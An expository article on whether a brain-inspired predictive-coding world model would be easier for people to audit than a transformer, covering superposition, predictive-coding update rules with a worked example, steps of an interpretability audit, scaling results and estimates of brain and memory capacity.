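# Would a Brain-Scale Predictive World Model Be Easier to Audit Than a Transformer?

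## What a cortex-like world model is and what auditing one requires

A cortex-like world model is a proposed AI design in which a layered network learns from experience to predict its own input. Many neuroscientists think the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns in roughly this way. Some researchers who favour the design also expect that people could look inside the trained system and read what it has learned. Today's large language models use a different design, the transformer, and reading what they have learned is slow and gives only partial results. The question is whether an AI that learned about the world as the cortex may do would store what it learned in a form people could read more easily than a transformer's weights.

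The term "world model" has a long history and no agreed meaning. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small model of reality in its head could try out actions there before risking them. Broadly, a world model is the part of a system that stores what it has learned about how things are and what follows from what. A system can perform well with a poor world model. The article describes a Harvard and MIT experiment in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed because it had learned a patchwork of local rules instead of a coherent street map. Nobody could have found this flaw from the directions it gave while all the streets were open.

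### Units, latents and layers

A household robot with a camera and an arm might work in a house whose owner keeps the back door locked. Each unit in the robot's network holds a number at any moment, called its activity, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, that learning adjusts. Some units get their activity directly from the camera. Others hold latents, which are variables that the model infers and that appear nowhere in its input. Whether the door is locked is a latent, which the robot has to infer from a bolt across the frame, a handle that won't move, or an earlier failed attempt to open it.

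In a generative hierarchy the latents sit in layers, and each layer predicts the one below, down to the raw input. A high layer in the robot might hold something like "back door, locked"; a middle layer would then predict a closed door with a bolt across it, and the lowest layer would predict the pixels. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes the neuroscience behind this picture. Areas of the cortex form a hierarchy, and every area that sends signals up to another receives signals back from it. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 that the downward signals carry predictions and the upward signals carry the errors in those predictions. In this scheme, called predictive coding, the errors quickly correct the current estimate of what is out there and slowly adjust the weights, which changes the world model itself.

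The two speeds affect where to look for what the robot has stored about the door. While the robot faces the door, the activity of some units can represent "locked". Once it has moved to the kitchen, those units take other values, and the fact, if it survives, has to be stored in the weights or in a separate memory. Rao and colleagues want a separate memory at the top of the hierarchy, modelled on the hippocampus, a brain structure that stores episodes.

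Researchers do not agree on everything predictive coding requires, but *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) finds enough consensus to list six requirements. The system repeats one computation across levels of increasing abstraction. Part of it predicts the incoming signal, and the mismatch between prediction and signal drives learning. Separate populations of units represent predictions and errors. Connections change through local mechanisms, without an error signal that travels through the whole network, and the predictions are probabilistic. The six do not require a unit to represent something a person could name.

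### Why transformers are hard to read

A transformer's wiring is not the main obstacle to auditing it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, each layer reads from a shared running state and adds its own output to it. Attention modules move information between positions in the text, and other blocks transform it at each position. Because the layers only add, an investigator can split the state at any depth into the contributions that made it up, a convenience few biological networks offer.

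Individual units can be hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, fragments of program code and proper names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A feature here means a direction or unit in the network that stands for one recognisable thing. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several.

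*Math for AI safety* (2026) works through a small example in which five features share two units. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, because feature 2 adds 0.31 (the cosine of 72°). Other cases produce worse errors. If only feature 2 is active, feature 1 still reads 0.31, and if features 1 and 3, which are 144° apart, are both active, the reading for feature 1 drops to 0.19. The arrangement is useful only if few features are active at once.

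How much an auditor can recover from a model also depends on the readout method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two rarely active features that share a single dimension. Every linear readout, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer. An auditor using the wrong readout could easily conclude that a fact is missing when the model contains it.

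Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units can arise even when features do not outnumber units, so finding such a unit does not prove superposition. But the argument for superposition depends little on the transformer architecture. It requires many features, each of them rare, and too few units to represent them separately. A predictive hierarchy under those conditions would face the same pressure to share units among features, unless its designers prevented it.

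### The algorithm and what it learns

People write a learning algorithm and other people can read it, but nobody writes what the algorithm puts into the network. Barez and colleagues say of neural networks in general that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Gütlin and colleagues specified only a small part of their model by hand. They chose five levels, a prediction objective for each level and a rule that keeps the learning signal of one level from reaching the next. A competent programmer could follow all of these choices. Training on short video clips then set 34,610,952 parameters, and no one could tell from the code what any one of them contributes.

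A readable algorithm does not guarantee a readable model. The two are easily confused in brain-inspired designs, because their algorithms are simple and each part has a stated job. Those stated jobs do help an auditor. In a generative hierarchy, the auditor knows in advance that a layer's activity serves to predict the layer below, and can compare the prediction with what arrived. But knowing a unit's role is not enough to determine what the unit represents.

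Some evidence also suggests that changing the learning algorithm may change what a network learns less than one would expect. Transformers are normally trained with backpropagation, which sends an error signal backward through the whole network. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves that, in a simplified class of linear networks, the weight changes prescribed by predictive coding approach those of backpropagation once the network is much wider than it is deep and its activity has settled. Its experiments also found close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers. If two algorithms change the weights in the same way, the networks should learn much the same content, and that content should be about equally hard to read. This inference applies only where the weight changes agree, and a cortex-like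 design would differ from a transformer in more than its learning rule.

### Why safety researchers looked to the brain

Interest in the brain as a source of safer AI predates most of these results, and readability was not its original focus. The fullest early statement is a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. It starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they mostly cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and work out what other people mean. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* groups the possible gains under three headings from a 2018 framework by the AI company DeepMind. Robustness means that the system responds safely to unexpected input. Specification means that it pursues what its makers intended. Assurance, which includes auditing, means that people can verify that it is working as intended.

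Only two of the roadmap's seven proposals are classed under assurance. One would use methods from neuroscience to interpret existing AI systems. The other would scale up Bayesian models of human thought using probabilistic programming. Such models are very different from a hierarchy that starts empty and learns everything from its senses. The remaining five proposals aim at robustness, specification or simulating a mind. Mineault and colleagues described many of the proposals as embryonic. They also conceded that humans wage war and fall for manipulation, so they recommended copying only selected properties of the brain.

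Rao and colleagues make the stronger claim that a cortex-like architecture would itself be easier to interpret than a monolithic transformer, because its representations would be structured. They propose to keep the world model separate from the networks that choose actions, and to build both from reusable parts at several levels of abstraction. For example, "go to the shop" breaks down into "leave the house" and "drive", and "leave the house" breaks down into smaller steps. Their argument is reasonable, but they offer no experiment in which anyone successfully interprets such a model.

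### The four steps of an audit

Auditing a model means learning enough from its internals about what it represents and plans to do to check a claim about it. Suppose the maker of the household robot claims that its model represents the back door as locked, so the robot will not lead a child out that way. Checking this claim takes four steps: finding the part of the model that represents the lock, labeling it correctly, tracing what it affects, and checking that the resulting account is correct and complete.

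To find the part of the network that represents whether a door is locked, an auditor could record the network's activity in pairs of situations that differ only in the bolt, and look for what changes. The hierarchy should help, since the lowest layers will register how the bolt looks and anything like "locked" should be represented higher up. But the fact may be encoded as a direction across many units, and it may not show in the activity at all when the door is out of sight.

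Suppose the search finds a latent that is high whenever the door is locked. It would be premature to name it "locked", because it could also stand for "bolt visible", "last attempt failed", or, if the owner locks up every evening, night. The auditor has to find cases that distinguish these, such as a door locked at noon or an unlocked door that has jammed. There may be no good word for what the latent represents. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not match any human category, and the robot's latent might mean something like "not worth trying", which covers locked doors, jammed doors and doors the owner has told it to leave alone. The label "locked" would then be right on most days, but it would mislead the auditor when someone frees a jammed door and the latent drops.

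To trace what the latent does, the auditor has to intervene on it. The auditor sets it to its "unlocked" value, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the model now predicts that the handle will turn and whether the planned route goes through the door. This step is needed because, as Shi and colleagues stress, a feature people can describe well need not be one the network uses. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the network to an explanation of the computation. The robot's planner, for example, might rely entirely on a separate record of failed trips. The auditor could then locate the latent and name it correctly, but changing it would not change the planned route.

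The last step, the check, is the hardest. It involves predicting what the robot will do in new situations and testing those predictions. It also means distrusting good scores. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train afterwards to split another network's activity into separate features, can do nearly as well on several standard evaluations when their directions have barely moved from random starting values. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can also find a real causal pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour. A claim that the robot will not go through a door could therefore be wrong because of a pathway they missed. Behavioural tests cannot rule this out, because they can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

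An audit also goes out of date if the robot keeps learning in the house, as Rao and colleagues would like future systems to do, so someone has to repeat it.

### No one has trained one at brain scale

A brain-scale predictive world model is still a goal, and today's large brain simulations are a different kind of system. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for up to 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), cites an earlier model of the whole human brain with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The achievement in these projects is running that many simulated neurons at a useful speed. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, whose structure came from databases of measured cell types and connections. It copies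 anatomy and did not learn a model of the world from experience. A working emulation of one person's brain, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects within decades rather than years, would also be a copy.

Trained predictive-coding networks are far smaller. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes its main challenge as training such networks with more than about ten layers on large image collections, and reaches more than a hundred layers on simple tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy close to backpropagation on image classification but leaves small transformers to future work. The network of Gütlin and colleagues, from October 2026, matched or exceeded two standard vision networks in how closely its activity resembled that of the human visual cortex, but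 the standard networks were better at recognising actions in video. It learned from clips of at most three seconds, six frames at a time.

Local learning on its own has been applied to larger models. *SOLO* (2026) concerns pretraining language models of a billion or more parameters with a local method. But a local rule is only one of the six requirements, and using one does not make a language model a generative hierarchy. The simulated human brain has more than a million times as many connections as the network that Gütlin and colleagues trained, though this is a crude count because parameters and synapses are not the same thing.

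## How a predictive-coding hierarchy infers and learns

The rules of a predictive-coding network are short enough to work through by hand, and most later networks keep the basic loop of Rao and Ballard's 1999 model.

A layer predicts the activity one layer down, receives the prediction error, adjusts its latents to reduce the error, and predicts again. This loop runs many times on a single image. In the networks engineers train today, the weights change only after the latents settle, and then only slightly.

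A latent in the middle of the stack predicts the layer below, and the layer above predicts it, so its final value is a compromise. Suppose one latent in the household robot tracks how far the bolt on the back door has slid across. The camera image pushes the latent toward open, while a higher layer, which has learned that the owner usually locks up, pulls it toward locked. The image should count for more than the expectation in good light, and less at dusk.

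### The energy and the update rules

Researchers call the quantity that the loop reduces the energy. Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding*, derive it from a few assumptions, chiefly that the activity of each unit scatters around the prediction from above in a bell curve. Taking the logarithm of the probability of the whole configuration, flipping its sign and dropping constants gives

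E = ½ Σ [ (x_l − μ_l)² / σ_l² + ln σ_l² ]

Here x_l is the activity of layer l (layer 0 is the input), μ_l is the prediction from layer l+1, and σ_l² is the variance of the activity around that prediction. If a layer has many units, the sum runs over all of them. Dividing by the variance weights each error by its precision (one over the variance), so errors on a noisy channel count for less. The logarithm stops the network from lowering its energy just by raising every variance.

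The prediction itself is μ_l = f(W_l x_{l+1}), where W_l is the weight and f is a simple function applied to each unit. If ε_l stands for the precision-weighted error (x_l − μ_l) / σ_l², then moving downhill on E gives two rules:

change in latent x_l = α × (W_{l−1} f′ ε_{l−1} − ε_l)

change in weight W_{l−1} = η × f′ ε_{l−1} x_l

f′ is the slope of f, and α and η set the step sizes, with η effectively much smaller than α. The latent rule has one term for the error below and one for the error above. The weight rule multiplies the error at one end of a connection by the activity at the other.

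The weight rule is therefore a local learning rule. The latent rule is less local, as Stenlund (2025) points out in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, because a latent needs a sum of errors from the whole layer below, weighted by the same connections that carried its predictions down. Casnici and colleagues add a rule for learning the variances, but it has two problems. With a full table of variances and correlations, a unit would need information from units it has no connection to, and when a variance shrinks toward zero, the weighted error grows without bound. Many working networks, including most of those described below, avoid both problems by fixing every variance at 1.

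The simplest version of the scheme also keeps only the most probable value of each latent, so an auditor who reads the latent can see which value the network settled on but not how probable the alternatives were.

### One latent, worked through

Suppose a network has one input, one latent and a fixed prediction from the level above that the latent will be 3. The input is 10, the weight is 2, f is the identity function, and both variances are 1. The input alone would put the latent at 5, since 2 × 5 = 10, while the prediction alone would put it at 3.

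The latent starts at 3, and the step size is 0.1. The predicted input is 6, which is 4 too low, so the latent increases by 0.1 × (2 × 4 − 0) = 0.8.

| Step | Latent | Predicted input | Error at the input | Error at the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Settled | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

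The latent stops at 4.6 because the two pulls on it cancel there: the error at the input times the weight, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, equals the error at the latent. The energy has fallen from 8 to 1.6. It can't reach zero because no value of the latent makes both errors zero.

Learning then reduces the remaining error. The weight rises in proportion to the input error times the latent's value, 0.8 × 4.6 = 3.68, so a learning rate of 0.01 takes it from 2 to about 2.04. If the same input comes again, the latent settles near 4.54 and the input error falls from 0.80 to about 0.76. The connection that carried the prediction of 3 also changes, in proportion to the latent's error of 1.6 times the activity of the unit above.

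The latent's final value depends on the precision. If the input is noisier, with a variance of 4, the latent settles at 4.0 instead, closer to what the level above predicted.

### What an auditor gets from the equations

The equations help most with tracing, the third of the four audit steps. A latent directly affects the rest of the network only through its own error and the error below, so an auditor knows in advance where to look for its effects. In the worked case, setting the latent to 5 would raise the predicted input to 10, reduce the error below to zero and increase the latent's own error to 2.

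Still, it is harder to change one thing and keep the rest fixed in a predictive hierarchy than in a transformer. If the auditor sets the latent to 5 and then releases it, the loop returns it to 4.6. The auditor has to hold it at 5, and then the layers above and below it settle into new values, including those nearer the camera. In a transformer, changing the running state at one layer doesn't affect earlier layers.

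The equations partly help with finding. Casnici and colleagues' model keeps estimates and errors in separate units, so an auditor can see at which layer the input departed from expectation. If the owner leaves the bolt open one night, a large error should appear at the layer whose prediction failed. But a latent's value also depends on the layer above. In the worked case, with an input of 10, the latent is 4.6 if the layer above predicts 3, and 5 if it predicts 5. An auditor who compares two scenes that differ only in the bolt therefore has to make sure the robot's expectations were the same in both.

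The energy also does not favour storing each fact in its own unit. Suppose a linear network (where f does nothing) has two latents with equal variances, one for "locked" and one for "dark outside". If we replace them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and adjust the weights above and below to match, the energy and all predictions of the input stay the same, but each latent now mixes the two facts. Training to lower the energy therefore does not favour the more readable version. Nonlinear layers can break the tie, but not necessarily towards latents a person would name. Sparse coding can also break it by penalising having many latents active.

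The energy does not help with labelling because it measures only whether predictions match. A reader cannot tell from the number 4.6 what it refers to.

The equations help little with the last step, checking. Low energy means that the predictions have fitted the inputs so far. The energy would stay low even if the latent tracked whether it was evening instead of whether the door was locked, so the auditor still has to arrange a case where the two differ, such as an unlocked door at night. But the network then produces an error signal that the auditor can read without waiting for the robot to do something wrong.

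### Sequences and actions

The network in the worked case explains a single, still input. Rao and colleagues describe two extensions that bring the scheme closer to a world model. One, dynamic predictive coding, applies the scheme to sequences, with higher layers holding information over longer periods. A low layer in the robot might follow the swing of a door while a high layer represents "leaving the house" for several minutes.

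Active predictive coding adds actions to predictive coding, motivated by the observation that even the primary visual cortex sends signals to the brain's older movement centres. In this theory, each cortical area computes two functions. One predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the other, called the policy, chooses an action based on the current state. Each function's output is an input to the other, so together they can track events as they happen or simulate future events to plan.

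A high-level state predicts the activity of the level below. It also generates a starting state for that level and its transition function, the rule that gives that level's next state. It generates these through a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets or modulates how another network operates. A high-level action generates a lower-level policy in the same way. The lower level then runs until it reaches its sub-goal, runs out of time or meets an error it can't resolve, and control returns to the higher level.

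Rao and colleagues give the example of a building made of a few kinds of room that recur in different places, with each room made of corridors. A network that has learned how one kind of room works can reuse that knowledge wherever the room appears. Implementations have solved small problems of this sort, including planning routes hierarchically and splitting handwritten digits into strokes.

This gives an auditor of the robot something new to test. The information that the door is locked may be stored in a generated transition function, which predicts that pushing the handle leaves the door shut, rather than in the activity of any latent. The auditor could test for this by giving that function a closed door and the action "push" and checking which state it predicts. However, the high-level state becomes harder to label, because it now stands for a whole set of rules and a one-word label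 would have to sum up everything they imply.

Separate policies make tracing easier because the auditor can check which parts of the state each one responds to, though a policy may not respond to the lock.

### The case for interpretability through structure

Rao and colleagues base their December 2025 proposal on active predictive coding. They propose giving today's large models compositional structure, episodic memory and actions tied to a generative model. Their argument for interpretability is based mostly on compositional structure. They write that adding their components at each level of a hierarchy would let language models "encode and decode structured interpretable representations".

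A hierarchy can be structured without being readable, however. The steps in the shopping example have ordinary names because a person chose them. A trained hierarchy would split the errand wherever doing so lowers its prediction errors. The pieces might match ordinary words, since doors and car journeys are natural places to divide a trip, but nothing in the training would enforce it.

The proposal also leaves open what goes inside the modules. Rao and colleagues say that each state-prediction network in the hierarchy could itself be a transformer, and such a module would be as hard to read as any other transformer of its size. The gain for an auditor would then come from the boundaries between modules, which show where a given kind of content should be and so make it easier to find and trace. That could matter a good deal in a system with thousands of modules.

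Rao and colleagues also suggest connecting an existing language model to the world model, so that the language model can turn summaries of the latent state into language. This would make the system easier to talk to, but an auditor would still need another way to read the latent state to check that the sentences matched it.

In their account, episodic memory mainly supports prediction over long periods and continued learning. The system would write surprising episodes to a separate store and replay them, in new combinations, during an offline phase modelled on sleep. An auditor might find a store with separate entries easier to search than weights. But the memory sits at the top of the hierarchy, which suggests that its entries record high-level latents. If so, the auditor would need labels for those latents to make much sense of the entries. Replay then moves the entries' content into the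 weights, where it is harder to locate.

Rao and colleagues cite experiments in which separating the world model from the policy helped the system transfer to new tasks, and early evidence that language models with a world model attached reason more coherently about physical situations. These results concern performance, and the article, a perspective, reports no experiment on interpretability. Rao and colleagues also count the router in OpenAI's GPT-5, which sends each request to a suitable model, as functionally similar to their components. Someone who knows which model handled a request still knows little about what that model has stored, so the article's notion of structure is looser than an auditor would want.

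### How far these networks have scaled

Networks trained by predictive coding have grown quickly since 2024, from a small base. Until June 2026, the best results were on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of the ImageNet photograph collection with 100,000 small images in 200 classes. The share of images misclassified there fell from 58.85% in 2024 to 44.69% in 2025. In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier reported in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* what they believe is the first predictive-coding network trained on the full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes.

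Their network has ten layers. The correct class was missing from its five best guesses on 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. The error rates for the single best guess were 33.81% and 32.35%. These results are close, but both networks perform at a level that is old for the field. AlexNet had a five-guess error rate of 15.3% in 2012.

Part of the improvement came from how the network is given the correct label. The usual method fixes the output at that label and lets the rest of the network settle. Kerjan and colleagues instead nudge the output slightly toward the label, then slightly away from it, and compute the weight changes from the difference between the two settled states. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 32-pixel images, nudging clearly beat fixing the output when training also used a suitable measure of error. The choice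 of measure mattered far more than the learning algorithm. Switching it cut top-1 error from 70.8% to 60.0%, while backpropagation came within 0.2 points of predictive coding under both measures.

The direction of prediction in this network is a serious limitation for a world model. Each layer predicts the next one up, from the image toward the label, whereas a generative hierarchy predicts in the opposite direction. The same equations work in either direction, but the direction affects what the network learns and what an auditor can see. Once such a classifier is trained, a single pass from image to label gives its settled state, in which every prediction error is exactly zero. It therefore behaves like an ordinary image classifier and gives an auditor nothing extra to inspect.

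Depth causes a separate difficulty. In a classifier, the error starts at the output and weakens as it passes back through the layers during settling. With a step size of 0.1 and weights around 1, the first trace of the error to arrive ten layers away is about a ten-billionth of the original. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it would lose this trace when adding it to an activity near 1. Kerjan and colleagues describe two remedies from 2025. Cédric Goemaere and colleagues adjust the errors instead of the latents, which leaves the underlying problem the same and made their simulations more than a hundred times faster. The method in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* varies the step size during settling and uses a substitute objective when it updates the weights.

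Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained the deepest predictive-coding networks so far, with up to 128 layers, using a method called μPC. They found that in the standard setup, activity either dies away or explodes as it passes through many layers. The energy, as a function of the latents, also forms a long narrow valley as networks get deeper and wider, so steps small enough for the steep sides make very slow progress along the floor. Transformers keep activity in range partly by normalising it in each block, but that seems to conflict with letting the latents settle. μPC instead rescales the signals by fixed factors that depend on the network's width and depth.

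This fixes the activity but not the valley, which keeps narrowing as training goes on. The networks still train, reaching about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits after five passes through the data and about 89% on small pictures of clothing in fewer than fifteen. Step sizes tuned on an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers, which saves much of the computation needed to search for them. But these are easy datasets, and Innocenti and colleagues left image-specialised networks and transformers for later work, so the deepest predictive-coding networks are not the ones trained on the hardest data.

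Settling also takes time. Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, count the sequential matrix multiplications needed for each weight update. Backpropagation needs 2L − 1 for a network with L layers. Predictive coding needs 2T, where T is the number of settling steps, typically about five times L. A ten-layer network therefore typically needs about 100 with predictive coding and 19 with backpropagation. The count assumes that all layers update at once, which current hardware and software do not do efficiently, so the real gap is probably wider.

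Pinchetti and colleagues cut the count by up to a factor of five with better starting values. They start an image's latents at the average settled values of earlier images in the same class, so the latents need to change less before they settle. This requires class labels, which a robot learning from its own camera would not have. For unlabelled data, they attach small associative memories that supply the starting values.

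After training, a generative network still has to go through a round of settling for each new input. Stenlund's example network uses 50 steps per image. He notes that the network could stop early on predictable inputs and run longer on surprising ones, which would suit a household robot that sees mostly the same rooms.

Special hardware might remove much of this overhead. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* suggests that local algorithms may scale competitively only on analog or brain-like chips, and calls for designing the hardware and algorithm together. Kerjan and colleagues, who work on training methods for such physical systems, consider it unclear whether predictive-coding networks could run efficiently on them.

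## How many units, connections and concepts a brain-scale model would hold

Kerjan and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, but a household robot would need to know many more kinds of thing. The numbers of units and connections determine how much hardware a model needs. The number of concepts determines how many labels an auditor has to get right, and the number of links between concepts determines how many claims the auditor has to trace and check. Nobody can count concepts the way neuroscientists count cells in a tissue sample, so estimates of how many concepts there are come from vocabulary tests, memory experiments and information theory, and they differ by factors of many thousands.

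### Neurons, synapses and columns

Papers usually say the human brain has 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 study of four male brains. He reconstructed the four counts, which range from 78.8 to 95.4 billion, and calculated that the average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion. Another group later used the same technique on five elderly women's brains, and their counts put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Age, brain weight or an undetected error in the method might account for the gap, but Goriely found no clear explanation.

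About a fifth of these neurons are in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the number at 16 billion and cites three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Individual brains in those studies ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. So 16 billion is a reasonable middle value, but the true average could be a third lower or higher.

Estimates of synapses vary more. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* estimates that the cortex has about 100 trillion spines, the tiny knobs on a neuron's branches where most excitatory connections arrive. It also gives about 30,000 synapses for one pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex. If all 16 billion neurons had that many, the total would be 480 trillion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves this kind of total because each synapse joins two neurons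 and would otherwise be counted twice. That would leave 240 trillion. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which would give 330 trillion for a cortex of about half a litre. A range of 100 to 500 trillion covers all of these estimates. The whole-brain simulation, with 47.8 trillion synapses, has less than half the low end of that range.

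Some theories treat the cortical column as the cortex's repeated computing unit, but the number of columns depends mostly on where a theory draws their borders. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta develops column-based models, estimates that there are about 150,000, with roughly 100,000 neurons each. Other researchers count minicolumns, vertical strings of around a hundred neurons, and the cortex would have about 160 million of those. Early researchers assumed that columns held the same number of neurons in all mammals, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* cites later counts in which neuron density varies between species, areas and layers.

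A predictive-coding model with 16 billion units would have fewer than 16 billion latents, because it also needs units for the errors. If half the units carried errors, 8 billion would remain for latents. We could not infer the number of concepts from the number of latents, since a network may spread one concept over many units or, in superposition, pack several into one.

### How much people remember, in bits

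Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, measured what people retain rather than counting the brain's parts. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he estimated the total in several ways and got answers of around a billion bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains one of the methods. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple choice, that could detect even a vague memory. Some experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how much could be guessed. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by the study time. He got close to two bits per second for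 every kind of material. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day for seventy years would add up to about 3 billion bits before any forgetting.

Merkle thinks the total is probably right only to within a factor of ten. The estimate also omits skills such as riding a bicycle, and it extrapolates to a whole lifetime from tests done within days. In reply to a 1988 critique by Lawrence Hunter, Landauer said he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying cognitive capacities. Similarly, the hardware of a brain-scale model could have far more capacity than the model's learned content requires.

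Landauer speculated that the brain has far more hardware than it needs for storage, and that the excess lets people retrieve facts flexibly. With 100 trillion synapses and a billion bits, there would be 100,000 synapses for every bit remembered. If a cortex-like model had the same ratio, an auditor checking it one connection at a time would spend nearly all their effort on connections that added no separate fact.

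*Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge in the Brain* reaches a larger total with a looser argument. An average person knows only a small part of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but also knows many everyday things that are not in it. If those everyday things roughly make up for the part of the encyclopaedia the person doesn't know, the person's knowledge is about as large as the encyclopaedia. The compressed encyclopaedia fits on two CDs, which is at most about 10 billion bits. No measurement supports this assumption about everyday knowledge.

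### How much of that is language

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a best guess of 12.5 million bits for what a person learns of a language, with a range from 0.8 to 40.8 million. That is only about 1% of Landauer's billion bits. Word meanings account for 12 million bits, the sound patterns of words for about 400,000, knowledge of how common each word is for another 80,000, and grammar for only about 700.

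They treat the meaning of a word as a region in a space with N dimensions. Before learning, the meaning could be anywhere in a wide region of size R. Afterwards, it lies in a small region of size r. They give the information gained as

bits per word = (N / 2) × log₂(R / r)

R and r were estimated by taking 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and measuring how far each was from its close neighbours and from distant words. This gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. At 1 bit per dimension and 300 dimensions, a word takes 300 bits, and 40,000 words and idioms take 12 million. The formula seems to be too low by a factor of two, because R and r are standard deviations and the usual formula for bell-shaped distributions would then give N × log₂(R / r). This hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right to the nearest power of ten.

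The number of dimensions is the weaker assumption. Earlier studies of word meaning used from 100 to 500, and Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledge that there is no generally accepted theory of what meanings consist of. They also left out several kinds of linguistic knowledge, including how people use context to work out what a speaker means.

Their lower bound of about 554,000 bits assumes that the learner is born with 40,000 meanings and only has to match each to the right word. It does not apply to a world model learned from scratch. The household robot, for example, would have to form the concept of a locked door before anyone could teach it the word "locked".

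### Counting words, objects and pictures

Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimate in *How Many Words Do We Know?* that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms such as "doors" separately. In their online test, 221,268 people each saw 67 real words, drawn from a list of 61,800, and 33 invented ones, and marked those they knew. Each person's score was the share of real words they marked minus the share of invented ones. The lowest 5% of 20-year-olds knew about 27,000 words or fewer, and the top 5% about 52,000 or more. A typical 60-year-old knew about 48,000.

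These totals depend heavily on what counts as a word. The 42,000 words belong to only 11,100 word families, which group words such as "nomad" and "nomadic" because someone who knows the first can usually work out the second. Earlier estimates ranged from 9,800 to 215,000, and the largest came from a 1946 study that counted every entry in a big dictionary, including names and inflected forms. Brysbaert and colleagues call their own figure an upper estimate of word knowledge, because a person may know that a word exists and little else about it. People can use fewer than half of the words they recognise.

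The vision psychologist Irving Biederman estimated in 1987 that people can readily tell apart about 30,000 kinds of object. He multiplied about 3,000 everyday names for objects by around ten visually distinct types for each, such as desk lamps and street lamps for "lamp". The total is proportional to the factor of ten, which he judged rather than measured.

In 1973 Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures and later asked them which of two pictures they had seen. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* gives their accuracy as 83%. Someone who remembered about 6,600 of the pictures and guessed on the rest would score that well. A review, *Visual memory*, reports accuracy above 90%, which would be equivalent to remembering more than 8,000.

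We can't tell from either number how much people stored about each picture. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the new pictures looked so unlike the old ones that a short verbal description might have been enough to choose between them. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes a harder test with 400 pictures of doors. Accuracy was about 85%, but it fell by 20% when the experimenters removed the details around the doors, so people had evidently remembered some of those details as well as the doors.

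In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues tested how much detail people remember about objects they have seen. They showed people 2,500 objects, then paired old objects with a new one of a different kind, a new one of the same kind, or the same object in a different state. People picked the object they had seen 92%, 88% and 87% of the time, respectively.

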